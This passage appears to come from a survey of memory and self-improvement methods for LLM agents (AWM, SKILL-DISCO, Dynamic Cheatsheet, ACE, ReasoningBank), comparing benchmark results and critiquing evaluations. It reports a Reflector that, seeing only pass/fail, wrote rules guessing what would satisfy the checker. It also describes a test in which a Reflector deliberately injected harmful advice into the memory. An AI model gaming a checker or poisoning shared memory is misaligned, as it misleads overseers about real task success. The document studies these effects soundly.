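The original WebArena experiments, now dated, used GPT-4 and online memory. Wang and colleagues compared AWM with other agents on all 812 tasks. WebArena's designers had made many of these tasks by filling different names into the same template, so Wang and colleagues repeated the test on about 200 tasks that each came from a different template.

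| Agent | All tasks | One task per template |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline with the same page format, no workflows | 15.0% | 20.5% |
| BrowserGym, the best published agent without human-written workflows | 23.5% | not tested |
| SteP, with 14 workflows written by human experts | 33.0% | 32.1% |
| AWM | 35.5% | 33.2% |

The 15.0% baseline is the fairer comparison, because BrowserGym's 23.5% came from an agent that also received each page's HTML. AWM's lead over this baseline fell from 20.5 points on all tasks to 12.7 when no two tasks shared a template. Similar tasks therefore seem to explain part of the lead but not most of it. AWM also took fewer steps per task, averaging 5.9 compared with the baseline's 7.9.

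Mind2Web has a training set, so Wang and colleagues could test both modes on it. The next table shows the percentage of steps in which the agent picked both the right page element and the right action. The baseline is MindAct, an agent that picks elements from a multiple-choice list.

| Test tasks | MindAct | AWM offline | AWM online |
|---|---|---|---|
| New tasks on known websites | 36.2% | 45.1% | 43.6% |
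| New websites | 30.1% | 33.7% | 33.9% |
| New domains | 18.6% | 32.6% | 35.5% |

The agents still very rarely completed whole tasks. The best success rate was 4.8%, on known websites. On new websites, the online agent completed 1.6% of tasks, fewer than MindAct's 2.0%.

The large gains on new domains are doubtful evidence that workflows generalise, although Wang and colleagues interpret them that way. In this test, the offline agent beat MindAct by 14 points even though its workflows were chosen at random from all the training domains. Workflows for a department store can't contain much about a forum. AWM's prompt format also differed from MindAct's, and Wang and colleagues didn't test that format without workflows on Mind2Web. Much of the 14-point gain may therefore come from the format, or from seeing examples of any web task. The online agent, which distilled its workflows from the test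 websites, scored 2.9 points higher than the offline one. That difference is probably a better estimate of what relevant workflows added.

Giving the agent both sets of workflows did not help further. On new websites it scored 33.3%, slightly less than with either set alone, and in the other two tests it scored higher than with one set but lower than with the other. Wang and colleagues suspect that the offline workflows made the online ones worse.

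### Reruns with newer models

AWM's advantage shrank when agents used stronger models. Wang, Gandhi and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on WebArena and measured a success rate of 36.3% with AWM and 32.7% without memory. Even without memory, the newer model did nearly as well as GPT-4 had with workflows.

By 2026, AWM had lost most of its advantage. Hajimiri and colleagues tested it on four WebArena sites, averaging three runs per site. With Gemini 3 Flash and at most ten steps per task, AWM solved 39.3% of the tasks, while a plain agent with the same step limit solved about 41.4%. AWM was ahead only on the forum, where the judge had mistaken the fewest failed runs for successes. Workflows also use tokens at every step because they stay in the prompt. A plain agent with a limit of 15 steps and slightly shortened page descriptions used about a quarter fewer tokens than AWM and solved 44.8%.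 With GPT-5.4-mini and Qwen 3.6-27B, this agent beat AWM by 5.7 and 4.1 percentage points, respectively.

The results are worse outside web navigation. *AdMem* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested AWM with Claude Haiku 4.5 on 707 tasks in eight domains, including household chores, text adventures and science experiments. AWM solved 312 tasks, compared with 388 for ReAct without memory, and did worse in seven of the eight domains. The exception was symbolic planning problems, where it raised the success rate from 33.3% to 43.3%. The paper presents a rival system and reports only one run per method, but *Evo-Memory* (2025), a benchmark in which agents work through a stream of tasks, also found that AWM did worse than ReAct. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, AWM averaged 49% on four interactive environments, compared with 57% for ReAct.

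*AdMem* offers two explanations. First, the distiller doesn't distinguish a step order that happened to work once from one that is always necessary. Second, the workflow it writes stays in memory for the rest of the run. This weakness may be less visible on web tasks because consecutive tasks on a site use the same pages.

Repeating the same tasks did not make AWM consistently helpful in one test. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *One Rollout Is All You Get*, gave agents a stream of 108 WebArena tasks, each of which appeared three times. AWM raised the success rate of one small open model from 20.8% to 22.7% but lowered that of another from 20.1% to 18.7%.

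### What abstraction adds

Wang and colleagues also tested whether AWM needs a language model to write its workflows. In a rule-based version, a program kept one run for each distinct sequence of action types (such as click, click, type) and deleted steps with invalid commands. It did not cut runs into shorter routines or add placeholders. On WebArena it also kept only one run per task template, which requires information a deployed agent would not have.

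This version is close to a raw-trajectory baseline, and on WebArena it did just as well as the abstract workflows:

| Version | WebArena, whole tasks | Mind2Web, single steps | Mind2Web, whole tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based, no abstraction | 35.6% | 43.4% | 2.0% |
| Workflows written by a model | 35.5% | 45.1% | 4.8% |

On WebArena, then, the gain over the baseline came from having relevant past runs in the prompt. Abstraction did not raise the success rate, but it cut the steps per task from 6.3 to 5.9, apparently because the agent copied some unnecessary steps when it was given whole runs.

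On Mind2Web, where whole procedures recur less often, the abstract workflows did better. A comparison with Synapse, an agent that retrieves complete training examples similar to the current task, supports this. When AWM kept Synapse's format but replaced the examples with workflows, step success with GPT-3.5 rose from 30.6% to 34.6%, mainly because the agent picked the right page element more often. Wang and colleagues think that complete examples bias the agent towards elements similar to those in the example, and that the placeholders in workflows reduce this bias.

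The other format choices mattered less. Writing the actions as sentences instead of code changed step success by 0.3 points. Replacing the description of each page with filtered HTML lowered it by 0.8 points, and including both the description and the HTML lowered it by 1.7. The filter may partly explain these drops, since it removed every correct element from the page 47% of the time.

### Knowing when to depart from a workflow

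AWM helped agents choose the right element on Mind2Web but made them slightly worse at choosing what to do with it. On known websites, offline workflows raised GPT-4's element accuracy from 41.6% to 50.6% but lowered its action score from 60.6 to 57.3. Wang and colleagues suggest that the agent sometimes followed the workflow when the page required a different action. Consistent with this, the action score fell more on less familiar material, by 4.9 points on new websites and by 11.2 on new domains, where the offline workflows were random. On new domains, the drop was only 6.5 points with workflows distilled online.

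The risk is greater when the agent can't depart from a workflow at all. In a variant of AWM, the agent could call a workflow as a single action, which ran all its steps without querying the model again. This works for logging in, where the steps are always the same. It fails on a flight-booking site where typing "New York" opens a list of nearby airports. The agent has to choose one, but it fixed the whole sequence before the list appeared.

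A text workflow can handle the same pop-up. One of the printed Mind2Web workflows includes a click on "{best-popup-option}", a placeholder the agent fills in once it sees the list. Overall, the variant raised step success by 1.3 points but lowered whole-task success from 4.8% to 3.6%. Agents called workflows as actions in only 18.5% of the tasks.

### Routines that run as programs

A major advantage of executable routines over text is that a system can test them before storing them. The system by Wang, Gandhi and colleagues turns a routine into a Python function and has the agent repeat the original task with it. It stores the function only if the function changes the page and the judge considers the task solved. On the WebArena shopping site, the agent solved 32.6% of tasks with untested text workflows, 39.0% with tested routines rewritten as text, and 40.1% when it could call the tested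 functions. Testing the routines seems to have mattered more than letting the agent call them.

However, the system may store a function that fails, because the agent can still finish the task without it and pass the test. When Hajimiri and colleagues ran the method with GPT-5.4-mini on the shopping site, 72% of new functions failed immediately, and more than half of those runs still passed the test.

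Guo, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *SKILL-DISCO*, describe a system that compares many successful runs before it writes any code. It works in five stages:

1. A model rewrites each run as a program, with loops and conditions where the run contains repetition or choices.
2. It cuts the program into parts that each achieve a subgoal, such as finding an object.
3. It groups parts from different runs that follow the same pattern, even if they differ in length or in the objects involved. Patterns that occur in many runs become candidates.
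4. It writes a specification for each candidate, including its inputs, when it applies and what should be true afterwards.
5. It writes a Python function and tests it on tasks that it did not learn from. If the function fails, the model tries again a limited number of times, and then discards it.

Suppose an agent finds a book after checking two drawers, a desk and a bed, and a mug after checking two shelves and two drawers. The two lists of actions have little in common, but in both runs the agent goes to the next place, opens it if it is closed, checks for the object, and repeats these steps until it finds the object. SKILL-DISCO stores this loop as one function. Unlike the fixed flight-booking sequence, the function uses the simulator's latest output to choose the next action.

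Guo and colleagues built the functions from one set of tasks and tested them on another, with GPT-4o as the underlying model. They added the functions to ReAct and to CodeAct, an agent that writes its actions as code.

| Agent | ALFWorld | WebArena |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 82.0% | 23.9% |
| ReAct with SKILL-DISCO | 92.4% | 29.1% |
| ReAct with offline AWM, as rerun by Guo and colleagues | 54.5% | 21.2% |
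| CodeAct | 96.3% | 20.0% |
| CodeAct with SKILL-DISCO | 99.3% | 22.9% |

CodeAct's improvement on ALFWorld is four more tasks out of 134, and ReAct's on WebArena is about 21 out of 406. Guo and colleagues split the WebArena tasks by their position in the list, not by template, so some test tasks may closely resemble the ones used to create the functions.

Comparing runs with each other made the biggest difference. When the system wrote functions from each run separately, it produced 43 instead of 5, and CodeAct's success rate on ALFWorld dropped to 53.0%, far below its score with no functions. Many of the 43 overlapped, and the agent often called the wrong one. Leaving the five routines as text lowered the success rate only from 99.3% to 97.0%. Turning them into code helped mostly by reducing the number of turns and making the prompt much shorter.

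Testing did not make the functions fully reliable. On WebArena, 21.5% of the calls ended in an error, and some mistakes cause no error. For example, the printed search function counts an object as found if its name appears anywhere in the simulator's reply, so a search for a "pen" would report success on finding a pencil.

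## Dynamic Cheatsheet and ACE: rewriting a whole text or editing single entries

ExpeL and AWM store lessons as separate items, but a system can also keep one running document and have a model rewrite all of it after every task. *Dynamic Cheatsheet* (Suzgun, Yuksekgonul et al., 2025) tested this approach on exam questions and puzzles. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) builds on that work but concludes that repeated rewriting destroys detail. Its system, ACE, adds short entries to a playbook and leaves the old ones in place.

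### A document rewritten after every problem

Dynamic Cheatsheet uses one model in two roles. As generator, it answers problem x_i with the current cheatsheet M_i in its prompt. As curator, it then writes the next cheatsheet:

ỹ_i = Gen(x_i, M_i), and M_{i+1} = Cur(M_i, x_i, ỹ_i)

Here ỹ_i is the model's own answer. Neither formula includes the correct answer, so the curator has to judge whether the solution worked and whether the method is worth keeping. It may also correct or drop older advice, and it is prompted to keep the document compact.

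This cumulative variant, DC-Cu, updates the cheatsheet only after answering, and it loses any past solution that the curator didn't copy into the cheatsheet. The second variant, DC-RS (retrieval and synthesis), rewrites the cheatsheet before answering, using the new problem and the three most similar earlier problems with the model's answers to them.

Suzgun and colleagues compared both with a minimal prompt and two stronger baselines. One baseline had the full system's detailed instructions, including encouragement to write and run Python, but an empty cheatsheet. The other pasted similar past answers into the prompt unchanged, so it is a raw-trajectory baseline. The table shows some of the results as percent correct. AIME is an American school mathematics competition, GPQA Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions, and the Game of 24 requires the solver to make 24 from four numbers.

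| Model and test | Minimal prompt | Empty cheatsheet | Past answers | DC-Cu | DC-RS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Game of 24 | 10.0 | 19.0 | 6.0 | 93.0 | 99.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Game of 24 | 12.0 | 10.0 | 11.0 | 14.0 | 14.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, AIME 2024 | 23.3 | 36.7 | 43.3 | 50.0 | 46.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, AIME 2020–24 | 6.7 | 30.1 | 39.1 | 38.4 | 40.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPQA Diamond | 59.6 | 60.1 | 63.6 | 61.1 | 68.7 |
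| GPT-4o, MMLU-Pro engineering | 53.2 | 51.6 | 48.8 | 44.0 | 51.2 |

The largest gain came from a single lesson, a Python program that GPT-4o wrote early in the Game of 24 test to try every combination of numbers and operations. Once the program was in the cheatsheet, GPT-4o kept reusing it. Claude kept doing the arithmetic by hand, so its cheatsheet never contained a program to reuse. On another puzzle, filling in the missing operators in equations, Claude found a reusable routine, and its score rose from 60.4% with past answers to 100% with DC-Cu.

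On the other tests, much of the improvement came from the instructions. Claude's score on AIME 2020–24 rose from 6.7% to 30.1% with the instructions alone, 39.1% with unedited past answers, and 40.6% with the distilled cheatsheet. The cheatsheet's lead over past answers was two questions out of 133 on this test and two out of 30 on AIME 2024.

GPT-4o did worse on engineering questions with either variant than with the minimal prompt. Small models and the reasoning models o1 and DeepSeek R1 gained little or gained inconsistently. Suzgun and colleagues explain that when a model rarely solves the problems, it fills its cheatsheet with flawed strategies. They also warn that a wrong heuristic spreads to similar problems as easily as a good one.

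### Brevity bias and context collapse

A full rewrite preserves an old lesson only if the model copies it out again. If a lesson had a 99% chance of being kept in each rewrite, independently of the others, it would have a 37% chance of surviving 100 rewrites. Suzgun and colleagues found that the curator sometimes replaced the old text with a remark that the previous content was preserved. They also point out that models read long texts better than they write them.

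Zhang and colleagues use the term "context collapse" for the sudden loss of accumulated text. In their example, Dynamic Cheatsheet was running on AppWorld, the benchmark of everyday chores in simulated apps. At step 60, the cheatsheet contained 18,282 tokens, and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. One step later, the curator had compressed it to 122 tokens, and accuracy had fallen to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent scored without any memory.

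The long cheatsheet had therefore raised the score by only 3 points over no memory, and the collapse lowered it by almost 10, leaving the agent 6.6 points below where it started. The surrounding prompt may be one reason the agent did worse with an almost empty cheatsheet than with none. The Dynamic Cheatsheet prompt requires every piece of code to be self-contained, while the standard AppWorld instructions encourage the agent to reuse variables from earlier steps. This collapse happened in a single run, and Zhang and colleagues don't report how often such collapses occur.

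Brevity bias is a more gradual fault, in which prompts revised over many rounds tend to become short and generic and lose the details that made earlier versions useful. Zhang and colleagues cite work on generating software tests, where repeated optimisation kept producing near-copies of "Create unit tests to ensure methods behave as expected". ExpeL's requirement that rules be general and concise carries a similar risk.

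The ACE paper names GEPA, a method that evolves whole prompts by trial and selection, as one that favours brevity. However, the GEPA prompt it prints for AppWorld is neither short nor generic. The prompt has separate advice for six kinds of task, some of it copied from details of single training tasks, such as moving files from March to a folder called Rome. GEPA's modest score on AppWorld is therefore weak evidence of brevity bias.

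### How ACE edits its playbook

ACE divides the work between three roles. In the main experiments, the same model, DeepSeek-V3.1, plays all of them.

1. The **Generator** attempts a task with the whole playbook in its prompt, and reports which entries it used.
2. The **Reflector** reads the trajectory and whatever feedback is available. It diagnoses what went wrong, states a lesson, and tags the entries used as helpful, harmful or neutral. It can refine its diagnosis over several rounds.
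3. The **Curator** compares the lesson with the playbook and writes only what is missing.

Ordinary code then appends the new entries and updates the counters. Each entry has an identifier, counts of helpful and harmful tags, and a short text. Because no model rewrites the old entries at this stage, a poor update can add a bad entry but can't erase good ones. In offline mode, ACE goes through the training tasks up to five times.

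Zhang, Lin and colleagues, the separate group that studied how continuous updating affects memories, print part of an ACE playbook from WebShop. Just over halfway through the run, the playbook had 32 entries and about 14,000 characters.

To limit repetition, ACE converts entries into vectors and compares them to find pairs with similar meanings. Zhang and colleagues describe this clean-up as work for ordinary code too. But according to an independent review, also titled *ACE*, the released code makes it an optional separate pass and uses a language model to write one text for each group of similar entries. The merged entry keeps the first identifier and the sum of the counts. Two entries that contradict each other may well be grouped as similar, since they concern the same subject, and the model would then have to reconcile them.

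The same review found that ADD is the only edit the Curator can make. The program recognises commands to update, merge and delete entries, but doesn't carry them out. Zhang and colleagues mention filtering out entries flagged as harmful, but the reviewed code never removes or hides an entry because of harmful tags, however many it has.

### One update by hand

This example is based on one in ACE's prompts, but the two older entries and the counts are invented. The task is to add up the money sent to roommates since 1 January. The agent has an entry recommending a search of payment descriptions, so it looks for words such as "rent" and "utilities" and gets a total of 79, while the test's expected answer is 1,068.

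The Reflector sees the failed test and a reference solution that takes the roommates from the contacts in the Phone app. It concludes that the agent used an unreliable source, and tags the entry about descriptions as harmful. The Curator finds no entry about contacts and writes one. The playbook changes as follows:

| Identifier | Helpful | Harmful | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| api-00007 | 4 → 5 | 0 | Read an interface's specification before calling it. |
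| pay-00012 | 2 | 0 → 1 | Find payments to roommates by searching descriptions for "rent" or "utilities". |
| str-00031 | new: 0 | new: 0 | Identify roommates from Phone contacts, never from payment descriptions. |

The old entry is still there, and the next agent receives it together with the new one that contradicts it. At this point the wrong entry has a slightly better count, with two helpful tags and one harmful tag, while the new entry has no tags. If the agent follows the new entry on five later tasks and succeeds, that entry will have five helpful tags and no harmful ones. The difference will then be clear to a Curator or a person who reads the counts, but the wrong entry will still be in the prompt.

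### What the counters can and cannot settle

One advantage of ACE's counters over ExpeL's votes is that the Reflector tags an entry after an agent has used it. If two entries conflict and one repeatedly leads to failures that the Reflector can trace to it, its counters will record those failures.

They cannot show what would have happened without the entry. If the agent would have solved a task anyway, any entry it followed can still earn a helpful tag. Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Memory from Unstable Growth*, measured how misleading this can be. They sorted the entries of each playbook into eight blocks by topic and, on every practice task, included each block with probability ½. For a block j, let z_j be 1 if the agent received it and 0 if not, and let y be the score on the task. The block's effect is then

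θ_j = E[y | z_j = 1] − E[y | z_j = 0]

Because blocks are included at random, tasks with and without a given block are comparable, so the difference in their results estimates the block's effect, averaged over the other blocks included with it. Across 81 blocks, the rank correlation between this effect and the number of helpful tags per entry was only 0.21.

The worst case was a rule from AppWorld to always pass "a concrete, non-empty string literal" as the answer when ending a task. Many AppWorld tasks expect no answer and fail if the agent gives one. With the block that contained this rule, a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model answered 69.0% of such tasks, compared with 37.5% without it, and the block lowered success by about 32 points. The Reflector had tagged the rule as helpful 123 times and never as harmful. Every task ends with the call that the rule describes, so the agent could follow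 the rule on every task, and doing so looked careful.

Pham and colleagues pruned the playbook to the entries with the best tags, up to 40% of its length, but the result was still harmful in three of the four settings where the full playbook had been. A smaller Qwen model tagged most of its harmful rules correctly, while the two larger models tagged nearly all of theirs as helpful.

The counters also can't show that two entries are each right in different circumstances. Suppose one entry is "pass an answer at the end of a task" and another is "pass no answer". If 70 of 100 tasks are requests for information, which need an answer, and the Reflector tags both entries correctly every time, the first ends with 70 helpful and 30 harmful tags, and the second with the reverse. Going by the totals, the second entry looks worth deleting, even though it is right for the other 30 tasks. The agent needs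 to know when each entry applies, but the counters don't record which tasks produced which tags. *RIZZ* (2026) addresses this by keeping separate playbooks for different families of tasks, with a shared one for lessons supported by evidence from several families.

The counters' role in ACE's own AppWorld results is unclear. The printed Reflector prompt for AppWorld includes an instruction to tag every entry, but its reply format has no field for tags, although the prompt for financial tasks does have one.

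### Results on AppWorld

Zhang and colleagues report the average of four AppWorld scores. On both a normal and a harder test set, they measure the share of tasks the agent completes and the share of scenarios in which it completes every variant of a task.

| Agent, with DeepSeek-V3.1 | Average |
|---|---|
| ReAct, no memory | 42.4 |
| GEPA, offline | 46.4 |
| Dynamic Cheatsheet, online | 51.9 |
| ACE, online | 56.1 |
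| ACE, online, starting from an offline playbook | 59.5 |
| ACE, offline, without reference solutions | 57.2 |
| ACE, offline, with reference solutions | 59.4 |

In the main comparison, online ACE scored 59.5 and Dynamic Cheatsheet scored 51.9. But that version of ACE had already learned from the training tasks, and Zhang and colleagues mention no such training for Dynamic Cheatsheet. Without this training, ACE's lead falls from 7.6 points to 4.2. Most of the lead comes from the harder test set. On the normal set, Dynamic Cheatsheet completed 58.9% of scenarios, more than either version of online ACE.

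ACE also scored higher with other models. With GPT-OSS-120B, ReAct averaged 34.6 without memory, 33.1 with Dynamic Cheatsheet and 42.2 with online ACE. With GPT-5.1, which was tested only on the normal set, the averages were 54.2, 58.9 and 65.8, in the same order.

The ablations suggest that adding entries instead of rewriting the whole text matters most. On the normal set, offline ACE averaged 70.3, compared with 53.3 for ReAct. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the small additions with full rewrites, ACE lost most of that gain and averaged 56.9. This is better evidence against rewriting than the single collapse.

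The other parts contributed less. Offline ACE averaged 55.1 on the four scores with neither a Reflector nor repeated passes over the training tasks. Adding the Reflector raised this to 56.8, and then adding repeated passes raised it to 59.4. Differences of this size may be partly noise. With five reflection rounds allowed, ACE averaged 70.3 on the normal set in the main experiment but 67.6 in a separate test of the number of rounds. In the separate test, one round gave 61.3 and ten gave 65.2.

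### What ACE costs

ACE is much faster and cheaper to run than Dynamic Cheatsheet, which has to write out its whole memory after every question. In online adaptation on FiNER, a benchmark for labelling figures in financial reports, ACE took 5,503 seconds and cost $2.90 in model fees, while Dynamic Cheatsheet took 65,104 seconds and cost $17.70.

The savings over GEPA are less certain. Zhang and colleagues report that offline adaptation on AppWorld took ACE 9,517 seconds and 357 rollouts, against 53,898 seconds and 1,434 rollouts for GEPA. According to a breakdown in their appendix, ACE used 39 million input tokens and GEPA used 204 million. But in this breakdown ACE made only one pass over the training tasks, with one round of reflection, while the accuracy experiments allowed up to five of each. Five passes at the same rate would need about 196 million input tokens, nearly as many as GEPA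 used. The breakdown also lists more rollouts for ACE than for GEPA, 2,075 against 1,455, but ACE's figure comes to about 20 per training task for the Generator alone, so it seems to count individual model calls.

A long playbook also makes every later task more expensive. On AppWorld, it raised the input from about 172,000 to 366,000 tokens per task. Caching recovers much of the added cost because the playbook is the same in each call. With GPT-5.1, 91.8% of the input came from the cache, which cut the bill for input tokens by 82.6%.

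### Learning without correct answers

AppWorld gives an agent plenty of feedback even without reference solutions, because code that calls an interface wrongly produces an error. Financial questions often provide no such feedback. FiNER, for example, has 139 possible labels, and choosing the wrong one produces no error. Formula, the second financial benchmark, requires calculations. The table shows DeepSeek-V3.1's accuracy on both benchmarks, depending on whether the model that writes the lessons is given the correct answers.

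| Method | Correct answers | FiNER | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | – | 70.7 | 67.5 |
| Dynamic Cheatsheet, online | yes | 74.2 | 69.5 |
| Dynamic Cheatsheet, online | no | 68.3 | 62.5 |
| ACE, online | yes | 76.7 | 76.5 |
| ACE, online | no | 67.3 | 78.5 |
| ACE, offline | yes | 78.3 | 85.5 |
| ACE, offline | no | 71.1 | 83.0 |

Without access to correct answers, Dynamic Cheatsheet scored below the model with no memory on both benchmarks, and online ACE did so on FiNER. Zhang and colleagues conclude that without reliable feedback, misleading signals can pollute the memory. Across four models, Dynamic Cheatsheet scored below the no-memory baseline in all seven online tests without correct answers, by up to 10.8 points, while ACE did so in one.

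Playbooks built from partial feedback can be worse than no memory. Pham and colleagues grew ACE playbooks on AppWorld in two ways, showing the Reflector either only whether a task had passed or the result of each test. With pass or fail alone, the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 19.2% over three playbooks, compared with 78.4% without memory. The Reflector had guessed what would pass the checker and written rules for it, including the one about always giving an answer. When it could see the failed tests, it wrote no such rule.

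More detailed feedback didn't make ACE reliable, however. When it received the result of every test, three playbooks grown from the same tasks in different orders scored 82.5%, 58.9% and 30.0%. The first scored higher than an agent with no memory and the other two scored much lower, so one successful run is weak evidence that the next will succeed.

### Weak and harmful reflections

Zhang and colleagues tested how much ACE depends on a good Reflector, again on FiNER, where DeepSeek-V3.1 scores 70.7% without memory. With that model in all three roles, ACE reached 78.3%. Replacing the Reflector with the weaker GPT-OSS-120B lowered this to 76.6%, and using the stronger GPT-5.1 raised it to 78.5%. GPT-OSS-120B is still fairly good at this task, scoring 66.6% on its own. The 78.3% also matches ACE's main result with correct answers provided, so the Reflectors probably had those answers too, which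 would have made their job easier because explaining a known error is easier than noticing one.

In a second experiment, they had a Reflector write deliberately harmful advice at regular intervals:

| Harmful reflection | Accuracy on FiNER |
|---|---|
| never | 78.3% |
| every 100 steps | 78.2% |
| every 10 steps | 77.0% |
| every 5 steps | 76.1% |
| every step | 66.7% |

ACE lost about two points when one update in five was sabotaged. Even with sabotage at every step, it fell only 4 points below the model without memory, which suggests that the agent ignored much of the bad advice. Unintended errors can do more damage. Online ACE without correct answers had fallen 3.4 points below the baseline on the same benchmark with no sabotage, and the worst of Pham and colleagues' AppWorld playbooks scored 69.6 points below no memory. A plausible rule that applies to every task, like the one about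 final answers, is probably more dangerous than obviously bad advice.

### Is longer guidance better?

Suzgun and colleagues designed Dynamic Cheatsheet to keep its memory concise, partly because long histories had worked badly. Claude solved 26.7% of the AIME 2024 problems with all previous questions and answers in its prompt, and 50.0% with DC-Cu. Zhang and colleagues argue instead that language models do better with long, detailed guidance and can work out for themselves which parts are relevant, whereas people often benefit from concise generalisations.

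Some results fit this claim. On DDXPlus, a benchmark for medical diagnosis, ACE raised accuracy from 75.2% to 90.2%, while GEPA reached only 76.4%. On Formula, ACE scored 85.5% and GEPA 71.5%. Knowing many specific rules helps on both benchmarks. The longer text made hardly any difference on a benchmark for writing database queries, where ACE scored 52.9% and GEPA 52.2%.

These comparisons vary the whole method, so they don't isolate the effect of the text's length. In the closest thing to a direct test, Zhang and colleagues limited the playbook on FiNER to 10,000, 50,000 or 100,000 tokens, and accuracy was 78.6%, 78.4% and 78.3% respectively. Either the playbook never grew past 10,000 tokens or the extra text didn't help, so ACE didn't need a very long playbook to get its gain.

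They also concede that HotpotQA, which asks questions about Wikipedia, often benefits more from brief advice on how to find and combine evidence. The Game of 24 needs only one reusable rule, as GPT-4o's Python program had shown.

In *DeepEdu-F*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) ran ACE on FiNER for even longer, 1,000 training steps, with a Curator that could only add entries. The playbook reached 919 entries and about 147,000 tokens. Accuracy on validation questions peaked at 56.95% after 150 steps and ended at 6.85%. By then, 359 of 500 responses contained no final answer that the program could read, up from 88 at the peak. The agent was failing to follow the task's basic instructions, which suggests that the playbook had crowded them out. Nguyen and colleagues blame irrelevant and competing rules, but the length of the prompt alone may have been enough to cause the failure.

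They then built a version in which the Curator can also revise, merge and delete entries. It may delete an entry only if harmful tags clearly outnumber helpful ones, so it would never delete the AppWorld rule with 123 helpful tags. On FiNER, final accuracy rose from 53.6% with the add-only Curator to 59.7%, and on Formula it rose from 70.0% to 80.5%. The new version also gives the Reflector a store of earlier failures, confirmed against the correct answers, so part of the improvement may come from better diagnoses.

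Pham and colleagues instead decided which text to remove by measuring its effect. They built three playbooks per setting and cut each one to the blocks that had raised success on practice tasks. They then compared the shortened playbooks, the full ones and no playbook on new practice tasks, and used whichever did best. Over eleven settings, this raised ACE's average from 51.2 to 67.2 with 60% of the text. Most of the improvement came from the choice between options, since choosing the best full playbook or none already gave 66.1. The shortened versions helped most when every full playbook scored worse than no playbook. On WebShop, the smaller Qwen model scored 43.8 without a playbook, between 24.3 and 38.3 with the three full playbooks, and 49.6 with only the helpful blocks from one of them.

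## ReasoningBank and trajectory-informed memory: lessons from failures, each with its conditions

AWM discards every run that its judge labels a failure, and ACE's counters don't record which tasks an entry helped or harmed. Two other systems address these gaps. ReasoningBank, developed mainly at Google, distils lessons from failed runs as well as successful ones. Trajectory-informed memory, from IBM, also does this and stores each lesson with its source run and the situation in which it applies.

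### How ReasoningBank writes and retrieves its items

Ouyang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *ReasoningBank*, describe an online memory that starts empty. The same backbone model acts, judges and distils, in four steps:

1. **Judge.** The model reads the task, the actions, the final page and the agent's answer, and labels the run a success or a failure. If the task was to list the most-searched products and the agent never sorted the list, for example, the run probably failed.
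2. **Extract.** For a success, the model first works out why the run succeeded. For a failure, a different prompt asks why it failed and how to prevent that. Either way it writes at most three items, and it must not mention specific websites or search queries.
3. **Store.** The system appends the items without merging or deleting anything.
4. **Retrieve.** For a new task, the system finds the most similar past task by comparing vectors, and puts all the items from that run into the prompt.

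An item has a title, a one-sentence description and a few sentences of content. In one of the paper's cases, the task was to find the date of the user's first purchase. The agent without memory looked only at a table of recent orders and gave the latest date. With memory, it opened the full order history and answered correctly. An item that leads to this behaviour could read as follows (the wording is invented):

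> **Title:** Check the complete history. **Description:** Summary tables can leave out older records. **Content:** When a task asks for the first, last or total of something, open the full list and go through every page before answering.

This item includes a condition ("when a task asks for...") only because its author put one in, as the format has no field for when an item applies. Retrieval partly makes up for this by returning an item only when the new task resembles the old one. The agent sees the item's title and content but not the original run, and at each step it must discuss whether to use each item.

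Retrieving memory items from more than one past run lowered ReasoningBank's success rate. On the WebArena shopping site, Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 49.7% of tasks with items from one run, 46.0% with items from two, and 44.4% with items from four. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the extra items introduced conflicts or noise.

Other papers' results for ReasoningBank may come from somewhat different versions of the system. *Auto-Dreamer* (2026) prints a version of the failure prompt for household tasks that favours concrete recovery procedures over abstract principles, and the version in *ExpHarness* (2026) allows only one item per successful run.

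### When the judge is wrong

The judge's verdicts on the shopping site were right 72.7% of the time, so more than a quarter of the runs went to the wrong extraction prompt. To see how much this mattered, Ouyang and colleagues replaced the verdicts with correct labels and flipped a share of them at random. Success rates were similar when 70% to 90% of the labels were right, and highest when all of them were.

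Random flips are probably easier to tolerate than the errors of a real judge, which tends to pass the same kind of convincing failure repeatedly. The distiller can then draw the same wrong lesson from many runs.

### Comparing several attempts at one task

Ouyang and colleagues also let the agent attempt each task several times, a method called MaTTS. In the parallel version, the model compares all the attempts without being told which succeeded. It looks for strategies that consistently worked and mistakes that explain failures, then writes up to five memory items. ExpeL also compared failed and successful attempts, but only in pairs. With more attempts, the model can rule out more false explanations, because a step that also appears in successful attempts is unlikely to have caused a failure by itself.

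Ouyang and colleagues tested this on the shopping site with five attempts per task, from which a model picked the best. The agent solved 42.2% of tasks without memory, 52.4% when the model distilled each attempt separately, and 55.1% when the model compared the attempts. Most of the gain came from having a memory, and the comparison added about five tasks out of 187. The agent solved 54.5% in a sequential version, where it rechecked one attempt several times and the memory also drew on its notes.

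### ReasoningBank's results

The table shows the percentage of WebArena tasks solved, excluding the map site (684 tasks). The last column shows the success rate of a single attempt when the memory learns from five attempts.

| Backbone | No memory | AWM | ReasoningBank | ReasoningBank with MaTTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.5 | 44.1 | 48.8 | 51.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.7 | 47.6 | 53.9 | 56.3 |
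| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41.7 | 40.8 | 46.3 | 48.8 |

On SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of 500 real issues from code repositories, ReasoningBank raised the success rate from 34.2% to 38.8% with Flash and from 54.0% to 57.4% with Pro. On Mind2Web's new domains, it raised step success by 4.7 and 3.1 points, though agents still completed fewer than 2% of whole tasks.

Ouyang and colleagues also stress the gains on WebArena tasks that span several websites, as evidence that the items transfer. There are only 29 such tasks, and ReasoningBank solved one or two more of them with each backbone, so this is weak evidence. In a 2026 retest with a newer backbone, Lee and colleagues also measured a smaller overall gain, from an average of 79.5% without memory to 81.7% with ReasoningBank.

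To find out what the failed runs contributed, Ouyang and colleagues built each memory with and without them, again on the shopping site with Flash:

| Memory | Successes only | Successes and failures |
|---|---|---|
| Synapse (stored trajectories) | 40.6% | 41.7% |
| AWM (workflows) | 44.4% | 42.2% |
| ReasoningBank | 46.5% | 49.7% |
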